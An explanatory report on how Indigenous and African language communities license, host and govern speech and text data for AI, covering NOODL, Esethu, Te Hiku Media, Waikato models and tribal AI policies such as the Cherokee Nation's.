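Okorie and Omino developed the NOODL licence with colleagues in 2024 because they thought identical terms for unequal users produce unfair results. A researcher in Nairobi and a large technology company may both download an open dataset, but the company has the computers and staff to turn it into a product first.

Whoever provides the dataset grants the permission. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from a law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya that helped to develop the licence, explains the main clauses:

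- Grant: users in developing countries may use, change and share the data without paying, and the provider can't revoke this permission while they follow the terms.
- Credit: anyone who shares the data must keep the names and notices that the provider attached.
- Share-alike: anyone who shares a changed version must use the same licence or a compatible one.
- Benefits: users outside developing countries must pay or provide some other benefit before they use the data.
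- Termination: a user who breaks the terms loses the permission automatically but can regain it by correcting the violation within 30 days.

The benefit could be money, access to computers or a share in the work of building a product. The provider chooses the benefit, ideally after asking the community. Users owe it before any use, so the clause covers testing as well as training. An ordinary share-alike condition would not affect a company that tests in-house and shares nothing.

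The tiers have some odd effects. A developing country is any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income. Tarkowski (2026) points out in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* that this included China in April 2026. Some of the world's largest AI companies therefore owed nothing. If the World Bank reclassified China, its companies would not have to pay for another five years. CIPIT also describes the favoured user as a citizen and resident of a developing country, so a Kenyan student in London might have to pay.

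The licence's rules on commercial use are confusing. According to Okorie and Omino, users in developing countries may sell products made from the data only outside those countries. Under that reading, a Nairobi start-up could not sell a Dholuo app to Dholuo speakers in Kenya, which seems contrary to the licence's purpose. But Tarkowski found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A start-up would need legal advice or a letter from the provider before it could safely build anything.

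According to CIPIT's *NOODL*, Maseno University in Kenya adopted the licence in 2025 for a collection of Dholuo speech, the first NOODL dataset. The people who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. It was the only NOODL dataset when Tarkowski wrote, so there is little evidence of how the benefit clause works in practice. The Mozilla Foundation supported the licence and also commissioned Tarkowski's report, which is mostly favourable.

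### The Esethu Framework

NOODL partly inspired the Esethu licence, which sets different terms depending on the user's continent and purpose. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) releases its data for non-commercial use under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and share-alike. Commercial users must apply for a separate licence and, unless they are African organisations, pay a fee.

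A business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. This definition deals with companies better than NOODL's test of citizenship and residence, although a foreign company's local subsidiary might still argue that it qualifies.

All the proceeds must pay for new datasets in isiXhosa or, if the contract's parties agree, another African language. Rajab and colleagues project that this could increase their first dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20% a quarter. Over the year, it would add up to:

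3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

If new recordings cost as much per hour as the first ones, 16% of the original cost would buy about 1.6 more hours. The projection can therefore hold only if sales grow much faster or costs fall a lot.

The first dataset contains recordings of eight isiXhosa speakers reading articles from a South African government magazine. Rajab and colleagues set aside 40 minutes of recordings by two of the speakers for testing, so testing is an intended use. The researchers work mainly for Lelapa AI, a South African AI company, and Way With Words, a transcription company.

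The framework promises that ownership will stay with native-speaking communities, but its contract gives the decisions to "the Parties", who are probably these two companies. The speakers received what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate, and may get more paid work if the licence sells. But the published contract terms don't give the speakers a vote on who may buy a licence.

### Traditional Knowledge Labels

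The organisation Local Contexts maintains Traditional Knowledge Labels, digital tags that a community can attach to cultural material in a public collection to explain where the material comes from and how others should treat it. A community can use the labels even for recordings whose copyright has expired or belongs to somebody else.

Kukutai describes the labels on the 1890 wax cylinder recordings of the Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, in the Library of Congress. Visitors to the collection can learn from the labels the tribe's conditions for using the recordings. Related labels for biological data can state that a community has set conditions for consent or is open to commercial use. Three Māori tribes have applied these labels to a national biodiversity database.

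The labels are not legally enforceable, and they do not grant or withhold permission or create any obligation. A non-commercial label would cover both training and testing a commercial product, but only as a request.

Such a request can still work, because many archivists and researchers want to treat the material properly and don't know whom to ask. An archive could also make compliance a condition of access, which would give the label some force. But labels do little against a web crawler that copies the audio without the catalogue page.

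### A company wants to test its assistant

Suppose an American company wants to test a commercial voice assistant on ten hours of a community's recordings. The table shows what the company would have to do under each set of terms, assuming the law requires permission.

| Terms on the recordings | Before the test | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Nothing | Credit, but only if it shares the recordings |
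| Kaitiakitanga Licence | Ask the guardian, who may refuse | Whatever the two agree |
| NOODL | Contact the provider | The payment or other benefit that the provider sets |
| Esethu licence | Apply for a commercial licence | A fee, which pays for new datasets |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels alone | Nothing that a court would enforce | Nothing that a court would enforce |

Only the Kaitiakitanga and Esethu terms clearly let somebody refuse the company. The NOODL provider could demand a benefit so large that the company gives up, but the licence is designed for sharing.

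The company could also try to avoid paying by hiring a firm in Nairobi to run the assistant on the firm's own computers and report only the score. The firm would owe nothing under NOODL and, as an African firm, might not have to pay under Esethu either. Because the recordings would never leave Kenya, the American company could argue that it hadn't used them.

NOODL and Esethu also lack separate terms for testing. Once the company has provided the benefit NOODL requires, it may also train on the recordings. A community that wants to allow only testing would need an agreement that names the assistant, forbids training, requires the company to delete its copies and limits how it may advertise the score. This is easiest under Te Hiku's approach, because Te Hiku already negotiates with each applicant.

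### Could the community enforce its terms?

Communities often don't own the copyright in recordings of their speakers, and Creative Commons notes that its licences cover only rights the licensor has authority to grant. Okorie and Omino write that a licence can also be based on a contract, confidentiality or technical protection, but these help only while the community controls access.

A licence is harder to enforce when data is copied through a third party. Suppose a student downloads NOODL recordings and posts them elsewhere without the licence, and the American company copies them from there. The company never agreed to the licence, so the community can't sue it for breach of contract. The community could still sue for copyright infringement if it owns the copyright and no exception applies, because a missing notice doesn't give the company permission. Similarly, Te Hiku could sue a customer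 for breaking the agreement for its interface, but it would have no contract claim against a stranger who got transcripts from that customer.

To enforce a licence, the community also has to find out that someone has breached it. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that licensors may be unable to trace infringers, let alone take action against them. As a precaution, the community can include a few invented names in the recordings and later check whether a model spells them exactly as the community's transcripts do. But a few names among thousands of hours of training speech may have no detectable effect on the model.

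Testing is even harder to detect, because it doesn't change the model. The community would probably learn of it only from an employee, a court case or the company's own announcement. But a company that wants to advertise its score on a respected test has to name the test.

A community may spend more on an American lawyer than it could recover in a lawsuit. Okorie and Omino note that damages are difficult to prove under standard open licences. Esethu's fee would help, since a court could use it to price the missing permission. NOODL's 30-day clause may weaken the threat of a lawsuit, because a company that gets caught can regain its permission by providing the benefit it owed from the start. The company would then have little reason to provide that benefit before anyone noticed the breach.

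Okorie and Omino propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. This would spare communities the cost of going to court. But Indigenous peoples often assert their data rights against the state, and may not trust it to enforce the standard.

### How do US rulings on AI training affect these licences?

In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Creative Commons says its licences don't apply to uses that a copyright exception already allows. If training on a recording is fair use, an American company can therefore ignore the non-commercial condition in Esethu's public licence, and probably the benefit clause in NOODL.

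American courts are divided on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, though one of them said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision doesn't settle the question for chatbots or voice assistants.

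The ROSS ruling is most useful to a community that already sells or licenses something similar to what the copier is building. A company that trained a Māori recogniser on Te Hiku's transcripts would be competing with Te Hiku's own recogniser, much as ROSS competed with Westlaw. A village that had never licensed its recordings would find it harder to show a lost market, even if it objected more strongly.

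These cases were about training. A company could argue that the law should allow more freedom for testing, since the model doesn't learn from the recordings. The community could reply that it created the recordings as a test and offers them for a fee, so it loses customers when companies test without paying. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

A signed agreement is safer for the community than a public licence, because a company usually can't justify breaking a promise by claiming fair use. That claim is more likely to succeed against a public licence, especially if the company can download the data without agreeing to anything. A community would therefore do better to restrict access to its data as well as license it, though this gives up much of the convenience of open data.

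### Do custom licences do more harm than good?

Tarkowski reports that NOODL's early critics included advocates of openness, who feared that it would restrict data that everyone could use. This is a serious objection for small languages. Suppose a researcher wants to combine and publish two speech collections, one under NOODL and one under Esethu's public licence. Each licence has a share-alike condition that requires the combined version to carry that same licence or a compatible one. Unless somebody establishes that the two are compatible, the researcher can't lawfully publish the result without special permission.

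A share-alike condition applies only to people who share the data. A large company could train on both collections in-house without triggering the condition, so the incompatibility would mainly hurt the open researchers whom the communities want to help.

Custom terms also take time. Marivate supports licences of this kind but acknowledges that they require building trust, which slows data collection. Te Hiku says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team can't answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. A university researcher with a useful idea may instead choose a language whose data has simpler terms.

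Esethu's own developers benefited from openness. Meta had released its MMS model for anyone to download, so Rajab and colleagues could train it further on their dataset to show that the dataset was useful. This reduced the model's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%.

Okorie and Omino accept that more licences will confuse people, but they don't think this justifies keeping unfair ones. They recommend clearer guidance, standard benefit conditions and tools for checking whether two licences are compatible. They also want funders to stop prescribing a single licence. In a story based on their conversations with African researchers, a funder puts a dataset under CC0 and a global company turns it into a translation tool that local schools can't afford. The story is a composite, so it can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why contributors might feel cheated even when everyone has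 followed the licence.

Geographic tiers also have a precedent in an old Creative Commons licence, recorded in ScanCode LicenseDB, that granted free use only in developing nations. Creative Commons has since retired that licence, but its *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* reports concerns that CC BY and CC0 sometimes enable extractive use of African language data.

The best reply to the objection is that a community may share nothing without such a licence. Rajab and colleagues mention a project that produced more than 5,000 translated sentences in the Namibian language Oshindonga but could not release them because no suitable African licence existed. Restricted access to those sentences would have been more useful to researchers than no access. If a language's speakers are happy to use CC BY, a custom licence adds complications without an obvious benefit.

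## What can a community control by running its own systems?

A licence works only if other people comply with it. A community that stores its recordings and runs its models on its own machines relies less on that compliance, because outsiders can't use recordings or models they can't access. This is the reasoning behind possession, the P in OCAP. But an AI system has several layers, and hardly any community possesses all of them.

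### The five layers of a system

In a speech recogniser, the storage layer holds the recordings and their transcripts. Training adjusts a model until its output for the recordings fits the transcripts. This produces the weights, a file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Computers run the model, and people use it through an interface such as an app or website.

| Layer | What possession lets a community do | What it still depends on |
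|---|---|---|
| Storage | Refuse a copy before anyone takes one | Backups and somebody to look after them |
| Training | Choose which recordings to use, or remove some and start again | Chips, software and often a model that a company has already trained |
| Weights | Keep using the model if a supplier closes, raises its prices or replaces it | Engineers who can update the model |
| Computers | Process recordings without sending them to anyone | Chip makers, electricity and repairs |
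| Interface | Decide who may use the tool and what happens to the material they send | Phone makers and internet providers |

A company can promise many of these things in a contract, but the community may not find out if the company breaks its promise. A community that holds its own systems can prevent the breach. This is clearest for the weights, since a company can shut down a model on its own servers but can't delete a file on the community's computers.

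Controlling one part of an AI system doesn't give a community control of the others. If a Māori school runs Whisper offline, OpenAI never receives the pupils' voices, but the school had no say over the recordings OpenAI used to train the model. If an archive keeps its tapes at home but pastes the transcripts into an online chatbot, the chatbot's operator receives what was said on the tapes.

### How Te Hiku built its recogniser

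Te Hiku Media started by controlling how its archive was stored. In 2013 it asked its elders how to share the archive online, and they agreed that the stories should be accessible. The large video platforms required users to sign over some rights, so Te Hiku built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). NVIDIA reports that about 20 Māori radio stations now use it, and that it holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of whom were born in the late 19th century.

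Transcribing so much speech by hand was slow, so in 2016 Te Hiku started work on a speech recogniser. A recogniser learns from audio paired with the exact words spoken, and Te Hiku had far more audio than transcripts. It therefore wrote phrases first and asked people to read them aloud. Elders came to the station to record, but the team needed more voices, including those of children and learners.

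In a ten-day public campaign, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. That is about seven minutes per person. Smaller peoples can't copy this as easily. If all five hundred speakers of South Sámi read for seven minutes each, they would produce about 60 hours.

The campaign supplied nearly 400 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to train a Māori-only model with free software from Mozilla. The team trained its later bilingual model from scratch on its own data, using NVIDIA's free NeMo toolkit. Starting from an existing multilingual model might have saved work, but Duncan and colleagues write that data sovereignty compelled them to use data collected with proper permission. The bilingual model has about 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for the large version of Whisper.

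Te Hiku trains its models on eight NVIDIA A100 chips in what its technology chief, Keoni Mahelona, calls a "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building". So it holds the recordings, the model weights and the computers itself, and it runs its own transcription service, Kaituhi.

Te Hiku still needed outside help. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, helped to build the first transcription tool with money from a New Zealand fund. NVIDIA supplies both the chips and the main software, NeMo. But a chip maker doesn't receive the recordings that its customers process in their own buildings, and because NeMo is open source, Te Hiku could keep using its copy if NVIDIA stopped supporting it. Te Hiku therefore depends on outsiders much less than it would if it sent every recording to a company's server.

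### Why a small recogniser can be enough

The memory that a model's weights need depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

At 16 bits per parameter, Te Hiku's speech recogniser needs about 0.24 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary phone. Whisper needs about 3.1 gigabytes, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes.

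A speech recogniser can be this small because the recording already contains the words it has to transcribe. The model has to match sounds to letters and choose between likely words, but it doesn't have to store facts such as the date of a treaty or the treatment for a fever. Te Hiku's model also covers only two languages, whereas Whisper covers dozens and can translate.

Small models also suit other narrow tasks. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, describes a model that replaced doubled vowels with macrons, turning *teenaa* into *tēnā*, with almost perfect accuracy on a small dataset. A second model distinguished authentic Māori from machine-translated Māori about 98% of the time, though it tended to label short sentences as machine-translated.

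The synthetic Waikato-Maniapoto voice is another example. Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng gave the model rules for how groups of letters sound, so that it didn't have to learn these from the recordings alone. They tried three free designs and chose Piper, which can run offline on a local machine. Fluent speakers asked whether a clip was human or artificial were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

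### Why this doesn't work for a general assistant

A general assistant has to supply facts that aren't in the question, follow instructions and write whole paragraphs of good Māori. The Waikato researchers tested downloadable chat models for this, mostly on consumer graphics cards, and the results were poor. A version of Llama 2 they trained further on Māori text wrote that the Treaty of Waitangi was an agreement between the governments of India and Asia. It answered another question by repeating the word *momo* until it ran out of space. Other models understood some Māori but replied in English.

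The researchers had little suitable training data, so they used Google Translate to turn English questions and answers into Māori, and a native speaker found such translations poor. Some models also couldn't handle macrons, because their developers had designed them around English text. One model wrote *tngata* instead of *tāngata* (people).

They then gave unmodified models a Māori document and told them to answer only from it. This helped in some cases. NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral and NVIDIA, gave reasonable answers and needed about 17 gigabytes of memory. But the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered a question about the purpose of a *korowai* (a cloak) with *he tiakareti*, which means "a chocolate". The software that searched the document for relevant passages was also built for more common languages, so the models may sometimes have received the wrong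 passage.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the report shows only a few answers from each. Newer downloadable models are stronger, so a community should test them before giving up on a local assistant. The community would still have to start from a company's model, because training its own would cost too much. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 chips, which cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, or $400 million to $480 million in total.

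Keegan eventually wants each tribe to own a separate large language model and train it on its own people's speech, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University republished. A tribe could hold the model's weights and improve how it handles the tribe's dialect. But a model built on Llama would also be shaped by whatever Māori text Meta had collected, with or without permission.

### What left the community's control in Hawai'i?

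The staff who run Hawai'i's Hawaiian-language school tests chose to use commercial models. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* describes how they spent a week in October 2025 examining 58 test questions whose statistics looked suspicious, for example because strong pupils often got them wrong. They wanted to find the causes and explain them to the question writers.

They uploaded the questions, statistics and 50 to 70 reference documents to NotebookLM, a Google service that answers questions using documents its users supply. They then downloaded its draft analyses and uploaded them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rewrote them in plainer language.

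| Material | Company that received it | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, statistics and reference documents | Google | Encryption, no use for training, chat history deleted after each session |
| Draft analyses of the questions | Anthropic | No use for training, standard 30-day retention |

The paper calls this a "closed analytic environment" and claims that it avoided data export. The environment was closed to the public web, but the questions still went to a Google service. Restricting a model to certain documents controls which sources it uses for its answers but doesn't control where the documents go.

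Anthropic didn't receive the secure test materials directly, but an analysis of a question can reveal a good deal about it. According to one draft, two third-grade questions required students to tell apart Hawaiian expressions with nearly the same meaning. Nothing suggests that either company misused the material, and the safeguards may well have worked. But the staff had to trust the companies to apply them, and possession is meant to remove the need for that trust.

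In return, the project got six briefings for question writers, all of which reviewers approved without major changes. The models were good at spotting structural faults, such as supposedly simple maths questions that required several calculations. They were worse at Hawaiian, and flagged as errors some constructions that Hawaiian speakers regard as signs of skill. Staff noticed this and kept the faulty advice out of the writers' training.

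The staff could have kept the Hawaiian text on their own systems and sent only the statistics, but then the models couldn't have connected a bad result with a question's wording. A local model could have read everything privately, but judging by the Waikato tests, a small one might have misread the Hawaiian even more often.

### Which other systems are in use?

Many of the best-known projects are prototypes, or belong to a company or university. Tanner and Kerry (2025) describe several of them in *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* The table adds the Māori systems and First Languages AI Reality, a project based at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

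| System | Who built or leads it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kaituhi, Māori transcription | Te Hiku Media | Online service |
| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | University of Waikato | Ready for use in May 2026 |
| Sámi spellcheckers, text prediction and translation | Research groups with Norwegian state funding | In use |
| InkubaLM, a language model for African languages | Lelapa AI, a South African company | Built, but no figures on use |
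| Guarani Mbya writing assistant | IBM Research and the University of São Paulo | Prototype, paused |
| Nheengatu language models | Researchers in Brazil | Experimental |
| First Languages AI Reality, speech recognition | Michael Running Wolf | In development |

InkubaLM has 400 million parameters, so it can run on modest hardware. Lelapa AI, an African company that also helped create the Esethu licence, trained it on 1.9 billion tokens in languages such as isiZulu, Yorùbá and Swahili, using the design of Meta's Llama 2. The model is for widely spoken low-resource languages, but their speakers don't collectively own it.

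Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu are Indigenous languages of Brazil. When the Guarani Mbya writing assistant raised concerns about exposing the language and culture, the project leaders paused it until the community reached a consensus. The Nheengatu researchers trained models partly on Bible translations, most of them by colonial priests. They labelled this text potentially "toxic" and decided not to use it in any public system without the community's explicit agreement. These are responsible decisions, but Tanner and Kerry don't report that either community holds the model weights.

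First Languages AI Reality aims to build speech recognition for Indigenous languages across North America. Duncan and colleagues cite it as an example of putting a community's needs first, but it was still working on its models in May 2026, according to the IEEE Spectrum article. Mila also runs a seven-week AI course for Indigenous people. In July 2026 its participants presented a teaching platform, a dental-care app and other tools they had designed to run locally, according to *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026). These were pitches, so it is too early to know whether any community will use the tools.

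### Who pays for the upkeep?

The cheapest local systems need little hardware. The Waikato researchers ran a compressed 7-billion-parameter model on an old gaming graphics card, using five to six gigabytes of memory. Training it further took 13 to 14 gigabytes and a better card. Te Hiku's setup is more expensive, though the price of its eight chips isn't public. Eight of the newer H100s would cost $200,000 to $240,000 at the prices above, before electricity, repairs and salaries.

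Skilled staff are probably harder to secure than chips. The Waikato researchers found that code could stop working within months because a software library it relied on had changed, so they saved each program with the exact versions of the libraries it needed. Even downloading a model can require a company's approval. To get Llama 3.1, they had to give Meta a name, date of birth, employer and job title, and then wait for approval.

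Funding also runs out. RNZ reports that the New Zealand government agreed to fund Papa Reo, Te Hiku's main language-technology project, for seven years from 2020. The Waikato-Maniapoto voice began with an unrestricted gift from Google. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) doesn't disclose the amount but quotes Keegan as saying "We can't rely on a large international company" to save the language. In September 2025, the university expected the voice to be ready in a couple of months, but Te Ao Māori News (2026) reported in February that it was still in testing.

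By May the voice was ready, and Keegan was discussing its guardianship with the three tribes of Ngaringi Katipa, who recorded it. Under ordinary intellectual property law the voice belongs to Katipa, but Keegan explains that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. A Wellington company, Catalyst IT, donated hosting and computing power for one year. After that, the tribes or the university will need to pay for hosting, find another donor or move the voice to their own machines. The last option is realistic because Piper's requirements are modest.

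Renting computers in the same country is a compromise. *Asserting IP and Cultural Rights with AI*, an advertisement from the supplier Catalyst Cloud, quotes a customer, Tohu Media, which is glad it doesn't have to buy, upgrade or maintain hardware and sees no loss of data sovereignty. The data stays under New Zealand law, but Catalyst Cloud has physical control of it, so the arrangement wouldn't meet a strict reading of possession.

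### Are local systems better?

Local systems are better at keeping recordings private, but they aren't always more accurate. Te Hiku's recogniser beat Whisper on Te Hiku's own test. The Waikato researchers tried Whisper's large version on a few Māori recordings, and it worked so well that they saw no need to train it further. A group that wants rough transcripts quickly could reasonably run Whisper on its own computer, if it can accept how OpenAI obtained the training data.

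A model's local origin can matter less for general knowledge than people expect. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models from several countries on 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions in | Home-built model | Its score | GPT-4o |
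|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85 | 82 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72 | 88 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46 | 73 |

A Swedish model for the Nordic languages also did much worse than GPT-4o on questions about Norway. Size explains some of these gaps, because the Thai and Nordic models have only 8 billion parameters. But the smallest model, a Chinese model with 7 billion, scored within one or two points of similarly small models in those models' own languages. Home-built models had some advantage, since HyperClovaX beat the much-praised French and Chinese models in Korean by about 15 points.

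These are national models from 2024 or earlier, and states have their own reasons for building them. Exam questions also can't measure how well a model uses a dialect or whether it handles restricted knowledge appropriately, which a community might care about more. But the results undermine the assumption that a model built by people from a culture will reflect that culture accurately.

Chae and colleagues also tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers and concluded that developers of national models had often neglected basic safety standards. A speech recogniser carries less of this risk because it only writes down what somebody has said. A community that runs its own health or school assistant would have to test it for safety itself, in its own language, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

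## Who can decide on behalf of a language community?

A language community needs a representative to sign a licence or approve a test. For an Indigenous people, the best representative is usually a government or organisation that its members can vote out or replace. But few of these bodies represent everyone who uses the language, and Hausa speakers have no such body.

### Six candidates compared

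| Candidate | Source of its mandate | Who can remove it | An AI decision or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal government: Cherokee Nation | Election by its citizens | The same voters | Adopted an AI policy in 2025 |
| Organisation mandated by tribes: Te Hiku Media | The five *iwi* (tribes) it belongs to | Those iwi, in principle | Turned down companies that wanted to commercialise its data |
| Language authority: Norwegian Sámi Parliament | Election by registered Sámi voters in Norway | The same voters | Helped to build a text archive for language tools |
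| Civil-society group: Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data network | Its members' support and expertise | Its members | Called for binding rules on government algorithms |
| Researchers' network: Masakhane, for African languages | Volunteers who choose to join | Members can leave, but speakers have no vote | Built a test in ten African languages |
| State: United States | National elections | National voters | Told agencies that serve tribes to adopt AI |

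The people affected by a governing body's decisions don't always have the power to remove it. The American Indian Policy Institute (2026) reports that the US government told agencies including the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Indian Health Service to adopt new technology such as AI, and that federal orders were arriving almost weekly, often with limited consultation of Tribal Nations. Native voters are too small a share of the US electorate to remove a president over such decisions, but they could more easily remove a tribal council that bought a chatbot that worked badly.

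Civil-society groups can find out what people want, but this doesn't make them representatives. Brookings' *Avoiding the next digital divide* bases its recommendations on a one-day conference about AI in September 2025. Most of the 200 attendees came from Tribal Nations or represented them. The organisers recorded the discussions, and Google's NotebookLM summarised the transcripts. This is a reasonable way to collect opinions, but attending a conference doesn't authorise its organisers to act for a nation.

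An accountable body may also know little about the language, since voters may not choose a chief for fluency. It therefore makes sense for the elected government to make the final decision but to require the agreement of speakers who can judge an AI system's output, as the Cherokee Nation's policy attempts to do.

### The Cherokee Nation's AI policy

Cherokee Nation Principal Chief Chuck Hoskin Jr. set up a task force on AI and data sovereignty in October 2024 and signed the Nation's first AI policy in August 2025. *Cherokee Nation prepares for the future* (Hoskin, 2025) describes the policy as a framework for all the Nation's employees and contractors, who need approval before using an AI platform and can lose their jobs for breaking the rules.

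Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy*, an account from the Nation's own news service, lists the approved uses of AI, which include summarising public information, brainstorming, drafting messages and writing code. Staff may not use AI without a quality review, and any use involving the Cherokee language needs the backing of fluent speakers. A governance committee can approve, prohibit or limit each tool.

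The task force gave more detail about outside suppliers. Starr, Bunch and colleagues, in *Report of the Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty, and Cybersecurity Task Force*, warned that people were already using AI note-taking apps without any assurance that the companies respected the Nation's sovereignty. They recommended a questionnaire for AI suppliers, which would ask for at least:

- a plan for testing and introducing the system
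- the sources of its data and the measures to protect privacy
- the arrangements for human oversight and for reducing bias
- an explanation of any decisions that algorithms influence
- a plan for dealing with faulty output
- the worst realistic outcome and how the supplier would prevent it

The last item is probably the most useful, because a supplier can't answer it with an average score. The testing plan is a weaker requirement, because nothing on the minimum list requires a test in Cherokee or gives speakers a part in judging the results. A supplier could satisfy the list with tests in English. The committee could easily add both requirements, because the task force let it finalise the questions. The task force also wanted a public web page where citizens could read about testing before the Nation fully deploys a system.

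The speakers' role is less clear. Most of the nine task-force members were IT or legal officials, and none had a job title connected with language. The committee they proposed would have a chair, a governance manager, "AI stewards" and a legal adviser, but no seat reserved for a fluent speaker. Anadisgoi doesn't explain which speakers must back a Cherokee-language project, or what happens if they disagree.

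Marketplace's *How tribal governments are exploring AI use and regulation* (2025) reports that the policy encourages using a secure, closed-source model. It also quotes Traci Morris, who directs a tribal policy institute at Arizona State University, on what happens when an employee pastes tribal data into a chatbot: "now that model owns and can be trained on your data". This overstates the danger, because many paid services promise not to train on customers' data, and pasting text doesn't normally transfer ownership. The Nation's protection depends on its contract and on where the model runs. "Closed-source" means only that the maker keeps the code secret, which doesn't by itself make a model safer.

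### Moratoriums and laws

A policy like the Cherokee Nation's applies to a government's own workers and contractors. A law could also bind companies operating in the nation's territory. According to the Native Nations Center for Tribal Policy Research's *AI in a Tribal Context* (2025), probably no Tribal Nation had adopted a law regulating AI by November 2025.

The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma took a more drastic step in March 2026. Native News Online's *First Tribal Council to Block Data Center Development on Tribal Lands* reports that its council voted 24–0 for a moratorium on "the advancement of generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) technology" and on very large data centres. The resolution also bars discussions with data-centre developers. Its meaning for AI is less certain, because "advancement" could cover building a model, buying one or perhaps just using one in a school.

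The moratorium applies within the Nation and its territories, so it can't stop a company elsewhere from training on recordings of Seminole speakers. Their language, Mvskoke, is also the language of the Muscogee Nation, whose government can still work with an AI company.

The Navajo Nation already has some of the rules it would need to govern language data. According to the Nation's *Executive Order No. 01-2025* (2025), its president signed a resolution on the official status of the Navajo language, Diné bizaad, into law in December 2024. The Arizona Daily Star describes a genetics policy from the same year that affirms the Nation's authority to decide when and how researchers share genetic data. The policy may be a good model for language data, because a DNA sample also reveals something about the donor's relatives, much as a speaker who provides language data shares something that belongs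 to others too.

In July 2026 the Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Naabik’íyáti’ Committee* (2026) proposed an AI policy statement and a working group on AI policy. The council posted the bill for public comment, including formal resolutions from the Nation's chapters (its local governments). This at least lets people who disagree record their objections before their representatives vote.

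The Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* notes that the United States has 575 federally recognised tribes, and potentially as many approaches to AI. A company therefore can't get permission for "Native American languages" from one office. Many of these tribes are too small to employ an AI specialist. The Wisconsin Court System's *AI Governance Tool Kit aims to support Tribal Nations navigating emerging technology* describes an online collection of policy examples and guidance that can help tribes evaluate AI systems before adopting them.

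### The Māori Data Governance Model

Whereas the Cherokee policy governs a tribal government's own use of AI, the Māori Data Governance Model is an attempt by Māori to govern the state's use of their data. Its publisher, Te Kāhui Raraunga, is the operational arm of the National Iwi Chairs Forum's data group, according to the Māori research centre Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga. The data group had an agreement with New Zealand's statistics agency, and in 2020 the two consulted iwi leaders, Māori organisations and 16 public agencies. Māori experts then wrote the Model.

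*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera et al., 2023) sets out eight areas of data governance, such as collection, protection and reuse. An "authority layer" of roles, policies and laws above these areas would make agencies comply. One option is a Chief Māori Data Steward, as well resourced as the government's data chief, who could hold agencies to account and set expectations for how companies, including multinationals, use Māori data.

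The Model applies to services that the government buys from outside suppliers, including cloud storage and AI tools such as facial recognition. Its policy options include conditions in purchasing contracts, a ban on sending certain Māori data overseas, a public register of breaches, audits and impact assessments. The last two could uncover a faulty AI system, but neither specifically tests how well a system handles the Māori language. An agency could therefore keep every recording in New Zealand and still buy a chatbot that writes poor Māori.

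RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reports that Te Kāhui Raraunga's later AI framework recommends an independent monitoring body, a public register of the algorithms that agencies use, and an overhaul of the government's Algorithm Charter. Te Mana Raraunga's *TMR Submission on the Algorithm charter* (2020) had already argued that a voluntary charter wouldn't protect Māori and asked for regulation with accountability and redress.

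Under the Model, agencies should obtain the explicit support of at least one collective Māori rights-holder for any new collection of Māori data. Requiring only one is practical, because a national survey might never start if every iwi had to agree, but it also lets an agency look for the most willing group. If the agency wants recordings of several dialects, one iwi's support should probably count only for its own speakers.

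Kukutai and colleagues warn that without real authority the Model could become voluntary guidance. They want a law on Māori data sovereignty, but say a mandatory data standard would be quicker. Under the Public Service Act 2020, officials who lead a government-wide function can set standards that agencies must follow, if a minister approves. In 2023 there were four such data standards, covering details like names and street addresses. A standard for Māori data would be binding, but a minister could refuse to approve it, so the state would still make the final decision.

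### When several nations share a language

The Cherokee Nation can't decide for all Cherokee speakers, because the United Keetoowah Band and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians share the language. Cherokee Nation's *Cherokee Language Consortium* describes a body that the three tribes formed with two universities. Each tribe appoints fluent speakers and second-language learners to the consortium, which develops new words and teaching materials. The consortium would be well placed to write reference answers for an AI test, though its published tasks don't include AI.

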